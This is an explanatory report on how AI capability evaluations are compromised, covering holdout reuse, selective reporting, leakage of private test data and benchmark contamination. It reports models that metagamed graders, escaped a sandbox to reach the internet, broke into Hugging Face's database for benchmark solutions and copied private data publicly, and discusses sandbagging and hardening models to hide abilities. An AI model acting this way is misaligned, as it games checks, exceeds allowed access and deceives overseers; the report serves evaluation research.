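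Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the bit count to bound the chance of a misleading score. If b bits are enough to describe all the earlier results, there are at most 2^b possible histories, and each leads the developer to submit a particular next model. Any one of those models would have been unlikely to get a misleading score if the developer had fixed it in advance. With feedback, the chance is at most 2^b times as high.

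Applied to the 200 measurement tasks, with a 5% chance of failure, this gives the following margins for the next score:

| Earlier results reported | Margin if they were full scores | Margin if they were only "pass" or "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

These are worst-case guarantees. A margin of 0.38 means only that this argument can't rule out an error of 38 points, not that such an error is likely. But the difference between the columns is large, and an evaluator can get the smaller margin by reporting less. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that keep modifying themselves and testing the result on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the method divides its permitted error among all the possible sequences of decisions.

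### Rationing the feedback

Dwork and colleagues also propose a *reusable holdout*, a hidden dataset that an analyst can consult many times through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has a separate training set from the same source. For each score the analyst requests, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the score on both the training set and the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst could have calculated this without help, and so learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
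3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is close to the truth. The number of requests can be exponential in the size of the hidden set, as long as the training score is rarely wrong enough to use up the budget. The proof assumes that the hidden examples are drawn independently from a single source.

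In a demonstration, the researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They then selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and a classifier built from them appeared to be 63% accurate on both. Thresholdout prevented this, but the accuracies it reported could be off by about 4 points.

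An evaluator wouldn't have to hand over a training set, because the candidate score can come from anywhere, as Dwork and colleagues note. The developer could predict its own score, and the evaluator would either confirm the prediction or correct it. But the theorem requires about 1.4 million hidden examples for 100 requests, an error of at most 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and at most one correction. Although the researchers don't intend these constants for practical use, even their demonstration used 10,000 examples, 50 times the evaluator's 200.

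Blum and Hardt's own solution, the *Ladder*, is simpler. It stores the best score so far and uses a fixed step size, such as 0.1. If a new submission beats the best score by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again, so the contestant can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. With a step of 0.1, the published score can improve only about ten times, so even a long series of submissions can produce relatively few different sequences of published scores.

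The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), no matter how the contestant chooses submissions. This bound covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. It again assumes independent draws, and also that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the organiser needs about M times as much data if a contestant has M accounts.

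The Ladder's guarantee doesn't help with 200 tasks either. With 100 submissions, a step of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem allows an error of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing that to 0.15 would take about 21,000 tasks. The Ladder may still work much better than the theorem guarantees, as it did when Blum and Hardt tried a version of their attack on 4,000 labels.

No such scheme can answer unlimited questions accurately. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can use n hidden examples to answer about n³ questions accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. Their attacker recovers almost all the hidden examples, one at a time, using about n² questions for each. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*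 (2014) lowered the limit to about n². The Ladder avoids this limit by not giving an accurate answer for every submission. For 200 tasks, n² is 40,000, far more scores than any evaluator would report, so the attacks that need only about 100 are the more realistic worry.

### Why competitions have held up

In practice, adaptive reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11–14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3–15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

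The drop in accuracy doesn't follow the pattern that years of reuse would produce. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they selected images from the same pool in different ways, average accuracy varied by about 14 points. They couldn't rule out that reuse had contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

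Kaggle's data avoids that uncertainty, because the site usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in 120 competitions, one of which had about 35,000 submissions. Even among the best submissions, any effect of overfitting was typically small, for example less than one percentage point of accuracy.

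Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that the models researchers choose among may be too similar to differ much in how they fit a particular test set.

This offers limited reassurance to an evaluator with 200 tasks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive reuse. Some of the competitions with the largest gaps had only 90, 100 or 209 examples in the public or private part, although the researchers attribute those gaps to noise and other problems with small test sets rather than adaptation. Kaggle also picks winners by their scores on the private part, so contestants don't benefit from fitting a model to the public part. A developer has more reason to exploit the feedback if the evaluator bases its final judgement on the same 200 tasks.

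The search may also now be automated. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its benchmark score. It found that frontier models tailored their programs to the benchmark even though nobody had framed the task as an attack. An automated search can react to small changes in the score that a person would ignore, which would undermine Blum and Hardt's explanation.

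Evaluators also often report several scores, such as one for each topic. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens Ladder-style protection, because a submission can be the best under one weighting of the topics without being the best overall. Many more submissions then count as improvements and trigger new feedback. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combining the rules by vote. They measured the gap between the best score on the reused data and the same submission's score on held-out data, and took the 90th percentile across trials. Averaged over the benchmarks, this gap was 4.1 points when contestants saw only new records in the overall score, and 8.4 points when they saw the topic scores of every submission that no earlier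 one had matched or beaten on every topic. They leave open how often this problem would arise in ordinary development.

### Picking the best of many private tests

A developer can benefit from repeated testing without adapting its models, by testing many versions and releasing the one with the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants as it prepared to release Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they rejected.

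The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers illustrated this by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the error on average. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

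Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that every company may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also objected that the large gains in the paper's simulation came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would differ. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison answered that this skips the main issue, because the company can still test dozens of models and choose which one to release.

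Arena is right that fresh votes correct the released model's score, however the company chose that model. A fixed set of test tasks doesn't provide this correction. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally capable versions, each with an independent 80% chance of solving any task. On 200 tasks, the lowest of the 27 scores would average about 74%, and retesting that version on the same tasks might not raise its score. An honest developer could understate its model's capability in the same way by adjusting the model until its score falls below a safety threshold and then stopping.

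### Several rounds before release

Suppose the evaluator tests several versions of a model before release, using the same elicitation and measurement sets each time, and tells the developer each score.

The developer learns less about the measurement tasks than a Kaggle contestant could, because it can submit only whole models and doesn't see the questions or the individual results. But it could, for example, submit a version of its model trained to fail at organic chemistry. If the score falls by 12 points and nothing else has changed, about 24 of the 200 tasks depend on organic chemistry. A few submissions like this would show which topics affect the score most, and separate scores for each topic would make this easier to work out.

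A score reveals the elicitation set less directly than the measurement set. Solving one more measurement task raises the score by exactly half a point, but an elicitation example affects the score only through training, together with all the other examples. Very different elicitation sets can therefore lead to the same result. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, got similar scores from 4 demonstrations and from 512. The limit of 7.65 bits per score also covers everything the developer learns about both sets together, and 200 written solutions contain far more information than 200 yes-or-no answers, so no developer could reconstruct the solutions from a few scores.

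However, the developer doesn't need the examples. It needs to know whether its hardening works, and the score tells it that directly.

The ten-kinds example shows how quickly this can undo the secrecy. The evaluator secretly uses three kinds of data, the developer can harden against seven, and the score is 20% if those seven include all three. Suppose the evaluator uses the same three kinds in every round. The developer divides the ten kinds into groups of three, three and four. Seven of the ten are not in use, so at least one group contains three unused kinds. Each group of three contains one possible trio and the group of four contains four, which makes six trios in all. The developer submits six versions, each leaving a different trio unhardened, and at least one version is certain to score 20%. The 42.5 percentage points that secrecy added in the first round are gone by the sixth, even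 though no example has leaked.

The evaluator could report only the highest score that any version has reached, as the Ladder does. Once one version had scored 80%, the published figure could not fall, so the developer couldn't tell when its hardening had succeeded. But the evaluator would have to keep reporting scores this way until the developer had committed to a version for release.

Drawing three new kinds in every round would also stop the developer from learning about the next draw, but the developer could still choose its favourite result. Each version has a 29% chance of scoring 20%, so the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − (85/120)⁶, or about 87%. If the evaluator retests the chosen version with a new draw, the chance of a falsely reassuring score falls back to 29%. If five versions of a model scored 80% and the sixth scored 20%, the evaluator should also find out what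 the developer changed before accepting the lower score.

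## How does private evaluation data leak in practice?

The scores an evaluator reports reveal its private data slowly, but other steps in a test can reveal far more at once, even seemingly routine ones such as uploading a file or signing a funding contract. The damage depends on what leaks, who learns it and when. A developer that learns the examples after handing over a model can't prepare that model for them, but it can prepare the next one if the evaluator reuses them.

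### Training on the developer's computers

So far, the outside evaluator with 400 tasks has trained its own copy of the model. But developers that sell access to their models usually keep the weights private, so an outsider may have to fine-tune through an API, an online service that accepts a file of examples and gives access to a tuned model. Uploading the file gives the developer the whole elicitation set. The developer also learns the protocol, because its computers run the training. The 200 measurement tasks pass through the same computers when the evaluator scores the tuned model.

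Providers have good reason to read these files, since an attacker can strip a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent for this. It can read the uploaded dataset line by line, have other models summarise all of it, and question the model from before and after training. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

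The researchers tested the agent on eight known attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless jobs. When it could only question the two models and couldn't see the data, it caught 1.4%.

These figures measure how well the agent recognises malicious jobs, but copying an evaluator's tasks would take no skill once the file was on the server. The study suggests, however, that an evaluator couldn't upload its data without the provider noticing. Training a model to answer dangerous questions looks just like an attack, so the evaluator would probably have to arrange the run with the developer beforehand, and the developer would then know which file to look at. Writing the examples in cipher might not hide them either. Some of the attacks used a cipher to get past content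 filters, and in one audit the agent learned the cipher from three training examples and used it to question the tuned model.

If the developer is honest and only the model is suspect, this exposure does little harm as long as the file and the logs stay out of later training data. Drawing the examples after the developer hands over the model protects against a dishonest developer, but an API also removes that protection, because the developer still controls the model when the examples arrive. The examples are then protected only by an agreement about what the developer will log, how long it will keep the logs and who can open them, and outsiders can't easily check that the developer is keeping to it.

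### Reading the data back out of a trained model

An evaluator that receives the weights can train on its own computers and keep the examples there. But the tuned model still carries traces of the examples, and the evaluator may want to share it, for example to let the developer reproduce a surprising score. The developer has the original model, so it can compare the two.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal the subject of its training data. They fed random web text to both versions and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They then translated that difference into related words. They also added an exaggerated version of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while it wrote, which made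 a model trained on documents about baking cakes produce text about baking in reply to unrelated requests.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models and specific details for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39% and specific details for 1%, even with ten times as many questions.

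It's possible to recover more with less access. The method of Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, needs only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. It starts the tuned model on an empty or nearly empty opening, such as "The", and chooses each following word according to

log p(word) = (1 + β) · log p_tuned(word) − β · log p_original(word) + constant

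With β = 1, the researchers' usual setting, a word's weight is the square of its probability in the tuned model, divided by its probability in the original. Suppose both models give an ordinary word a probability of 20%, while fine-tuning has raised a technical term from 0.1% to 3%. The tuned model would normally pick the ordinary word almost seven times as often as the technical term. The weights are 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2 for the ordinary word and 0.03²/0.001 = 0.9 for the technical term, so the technical term becomes 4.5 times as likely as the ordinary word.

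The method recovered several exact names, numbers or procedures from 16 of 20 models trained on invented facts. The researchers also tested it on models trained on question-and-answer data from four public reasoning benchmarks, which is closer to what an evaluator does. For models trained on a single benchmark without written-out reasoning, the method got the top grade every time. That grade required identifying the subject, the type of task and the format, so it mostly measures whether the kind of data leaked, but the method also recovered some invented names from the questions word for word.

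They also found that Claude, which had written the documents containing the invented facts, kept using the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, for unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25–56% of the documents in four of the five collections, and in text from the tuned models. This should worry evaluators that use a language model to write demonstrations, because a developer that recognised such a pattern could guess which model had written them and use it to generate more like them.

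Minder and colleagues found that when they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) got around much of this protection. Its method runs both models over ordinary text, records which tokens fine-tuning boosted most at each position, and counts how often each one recurs. This found more relevant tokens than the earlier method at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data.

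A variant of their method partly separated the subjects when a model had learned two at once. In the ten-kinds example, that might be enough for the developer to identify the three kinds the evaluator had drawn, without recovering any examples, and harden the next model against them.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. This worked in two small demonstrations, one on hidden behaviours and the other on newly learned knowledge.

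A developer can also deliberately train a model to leak an evaluator's data, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After someone else fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat the private questions.

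Using only requests to the tuned model, the provider recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly with no advance knowledge of the private data, and up to 94.9% when it knew their opening words. The attack depends on training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular training programs. An evaluator that trains only on the answers should be much safer from this attack, although its written solutions might still leave the other kinds of traces.

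It's unclear how well any of this would work on an elicitation set of 200 tasks. Minder and colleagues used up to 40,000 training documents for a single model, and found that training on fewer left weaker traces. But evaluators often train on a few examples hundreds of times, which could make the model memorize them. These studies didn't test small sets repeated that often. All the methods require the tuned model or its outputs, so the developer has nothing to compare if the evaluator trains privately and shares neither.

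### When a developer pays for the test

A developer that owns the evaluation examples doesn't need to extract them. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to measure AI progress. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that set, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

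The contract also barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the benchmark's announcement in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about these arrangements. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to discuss the problems by email or type them into online editors. Those precautions may have kept the problems from outsiders, but not from OpenAI. Epoch later acknowledged that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent".

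Epoch also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the material. Its lead mathematician believed that OpenAI's reported score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. A company could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to compare successive versions of its model as often as it liked, with no outside evaluator to limit the feedback.

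The 50-problem holdout is a sensible protection against an inflated score, because a model can't memorise solutions that its developer doesn't have. It would be much weaker against a developer trying to hide an ability, because training a model to fail on a problem requires the problem statement but not the solution. Hardening the model against demonstrations probably requires solutions, but a developer could write its own or have a stronger model produce them.

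OpenAI had no obvious reason to want a low score on FrontierMath, since success at hard mathematics is good publicity. But the same contract for a test of bioweapons knowledge would give the exact examples to the party with the most to gain from preparing for them. The FrontierMath arrangement is now public. Epoch AI's page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. Twelve of the benchmark's 338 problems are public.

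### Writers, papers and transcripts

Private examples can also lose their value without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the outside evaluator hires five specialists to write its 400 tasks. Their contracts forbid them to pass on those tasks, but probably don't stop them from writing similar ones for a developer that wants training data. In a narrow field, the evaluator and the developer may well hire the same people.

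The developer would then have the same kind of data as the evaluator, from the same writers. RepNoise failed against harmful questions from a different collection, and using the same writers could remove the difference that made it fail. The evaluator would not notice, because all 400 of its tasks would still be secret.

A published paper describing an evaluation usually reveals the protocol and the kind of data to everyone, including models later trained on the paper. An evaluator that follows Kerckhoffs's principle has already accepted this. But supporting material, such as grading code, may reveal more than the evaluator intended.

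A transcript of a test contains the task, the model's attempt and sometimes the grader's verdict. If the evaluator publishes it, or the developer trains on its own logs, a later model may learn the exact example. Learning the example matters only if the evaluator reuses it, but transcripts can also teach a model what tests look like in general.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that researchers had found that frontier models were increasingly looking for ways to cheat on evaluations, and apparently recognised when they were being evaluated. The week before, the UK's AI Security Institute had said that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity evaluations. Cheating doesn't prove that a model has recognised a test, because the model might take the same shortcuts in ordinary work.

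OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides more direct evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the models discussed in their written reasoning what the grader would check and whether the answers they had found would pass. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*. It fits with Jang and colleagues' finding that frontier models can reason about resisting their training.

The model learns from the leak here that a test exists, and perhaps some of its protocol. That can be enough to ruin a test that relies on prompting, since a model that knows when it is being tested can use that knowledge to decide when to sandbag. Fine-tuning should be less vulnerable, unless the model can tell the elicitation set from the measurement set, for example because the evaluator formats them differently.

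### Models that went looking for the answers

The same evaluation led to the most serious known leak of test data by models themselves. OpenAI was running it internally on several models, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit known software flaws. Although the models weren't supposed to have internet access, they got it, shared what they learned through an improvised message board and began searching for solutions.

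OpenAI (2026), in its first public account, said the models had obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. According to Axios, Hugging Face found that the only customer assets the models had accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, stored in five datasets.

An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. They copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset there. The model under test had already learned exact solutions, and the public copy exposed the data to anyone who found it, including other developers and programs that collect training text. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets. OpenAI disclosed the copying in a fuller account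 in August.

The stolen solutions didn't improve the models' scores. OpenAI explains that some of the models had read the benchmark's paper and its public code, which made the expected answers easy to work out. Most had already cheated in this way to get the right answer to their task. But according to the paper, the grader also checks whether a model has exploited the intended flaw, so the models kept looking for the official solutions. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't have this check, and that unpublished change only made cheating easier. The public code had therefore compromised the test before the models took any private files.

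Task difficulty seems to have played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training probably contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to recreate a program but gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward for completing the task.

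These models were trying to raise their scores, which is the opposite of sandbagging. But a model that can find solutions on someone else's servers might also find out which tasks an evaluator plans to measure, and a sandbagging model could use that information to choose which ones to underperform on.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity sooner. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI didn't connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked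 Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company began moving risky work into more isolated test environments with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during all training and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring existed before July but didn't cover the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

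Outside evaluators face the same danger. OpenAI later reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models for cybersecurity risks, had misconfigured an environment meant to be isolated, which gave the models access to the public internet.

Capability elicitation can make this kind of leak more likely. In July, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out how much the models could do. In a later test based on the incident, the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. An evaluator measuring the upper limit of a model's ability would normally remove such restraints, so it can't rely on them to keep the model away from private data.

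## What does benchmark contamination teach, and where does the comparison break?

OpenAI's models took solutions from Hugging Face while a test was running. More often, test items or close copies of them reach a model earlier, through its training data. This is called *contamination*, and researchers have several methods for detecting it that an evaluator who suspects a leak might use. Most of this work is about scores that are too high, but for an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, scores that are too low are the greater concern.

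### A benchmark that models had memorised

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a real problem and the code from before anyone fixed it, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that they stop.

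OpenAI saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which wasn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when it was added to the software, so the model had probably learned about it from the release notes.

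OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, tests and official fix. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the model's answer based on what had worked so far. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the fix and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

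GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from the task's ID and part of a sentence in its description, including a check on the password that the hint hadn't mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment there word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

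These examples show that all three models had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting the scores.

The same audit found an unrelated problem, faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, couldn't solve consistently, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If a model can't pass those without inside knowledge, the most it can score without such knowledge is about 84%.

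Faulty tests understate a model's capability, while contamination overstates it. The two can interact, because a model that has memorized the official fix can reproduce the function name that a faulty test expects.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026. The problem this time was faulty tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken.

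A model may also look up the answer during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch still runs 484 of the tasks. To prevent lookups, it blocks network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix. These precautions don't help if the model already memorized the fix in training.

### Searching the data and questioning the model

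If a developer allows access to its training data, researchers can search it for passages that also appear in the test, a method called *overlap search*. OpenAI counted a match of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a match of 50 characters for GPT-4. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) used text matching to check 513 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and flagged 13.8% of them. Reddy also tried two other methods and concluded that no single one was enough.

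Overlap search can wrongly flag text as contaminated, for example when two different algebra questions have the same list of answer options. It also misses copies that use different words. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that accepts approximate matches, lists 36 examples that only the approximate search flagged. In many of them, the training text shared the question's content but not its wording.

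Researchers who don't have the training data can test for *verbatim completion* by giving a model part of a test item and checking whether it continues word for word. OpenAI's interrogation was an elaborate version of this test. Quoting an unusual comment exactly is strong evidence that the model trained on it, but failing to quote it proves little, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

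Another approach is to remove the help that a model should need. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find online. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on it without search tools or extended thinking, the model still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers involved long chains of deduction. Among the shorter answers, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With tools, the model scored 86.9%, so memorisation probably explains only a small part of its score.

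Benchmark authors can also add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to their files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists several models that have since reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The Gemini result comes from an earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*.

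A model that reproduces a canary string has trained on text containing it, but that text may have been a blog post about evaluations rather than the test itself. Google filters out text that contains benchmark questions, not documents with canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this works better because it also catches questions copied without the string. The commenter and the post's author both favoured using the two methods together.

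Canary strings work only if the developer wants to avoid the data. A developer that wanted to prepare for a test could find the test data by searching for the string.

### Statistical tests

A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. The difference is too small to be reliable for one question, so statistical detectors combine the evidence from many questions.

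Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such detectors on 25 models. Only 201 of their 335 verdicts were correct. Each detector failed in its own way:

| Detector | How it works | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect questions with similar questions the model hasn't seen | Mistakes differences between the two sets for contamination |
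| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Uses artificial text when no unseen questions are available | Needs far more text than a benchmark contains |
| CoDeC | Shows the model another item from the same dataset and checks whether its confidence falls | Can't tell which part of a dataset the model trained on |

The first detector worked best with a good comparison set. But it falsely flagged parts of two benchmarks as OLMo 2 training data, and it failed to detect one medical dataset in all seven medical models that had trained on it.

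Ordinary training can also remove evidence of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) contaminated models with half the questions from six benchmarks and tried ten detectors. They measured how often a detector gave a higher suspicion score to a question the model had seen than to one it hadn't, so random guessing would score 50%. Three common detectors averaged about 73% on one model, then about 58% after a short period of reinforcement learning on clean questions, and close to 50% after a longer run. The model kept most of the benchmark points it had gained from contamination.

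The researchers traced this mainly to *clipping*, a common technique that limits how much a single attempt can change the model. When they turned clipping off, one of the detectors lost only about 2 points instead of 14. They also contaminated finished reasoning models by further training them on worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detector performed close to chance. Training on some questions had also made the model more confident on similar ones it hadn't seen, so the detectors had little difference to pick up.

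### Fresh twin tests

Researchers can also write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether models do worse on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model.

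The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved about as many problems from each set in 15 minutes. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k got similar scores on both.

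Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Those that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these had also been trained on some of the old problems, but were good enough at arithmetic that it made no difference.

A twin test only works while it stays out of training data. The researchers kept GSM1k private, but testing commercial models meant sending the problems to the developers' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that detection methods can find past contamination but can't guarantee that a test will stay uncontaminated.

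### Similar tasks can be enough

A twin test can also miss contamination entirely if training on some test items improves the model on all items of that type.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first clear warning that training on inexact copies of test questions can inflate a model's score. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small model, on reworded MMLU questions that overlap search couldn't match to the originals. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's. Training on a Chinese translation of the questions instead raised the score to 80.9%.

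To find such copies, Yang and colleagues first searched for training texts similar in meaning to each test problem, then had GPT-4 judge whether they were the same problem. They found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval coding test in a dataset that GPT-3.5 had generated. A developer can therefore contaminate its model by accident when it trains on another model's output.

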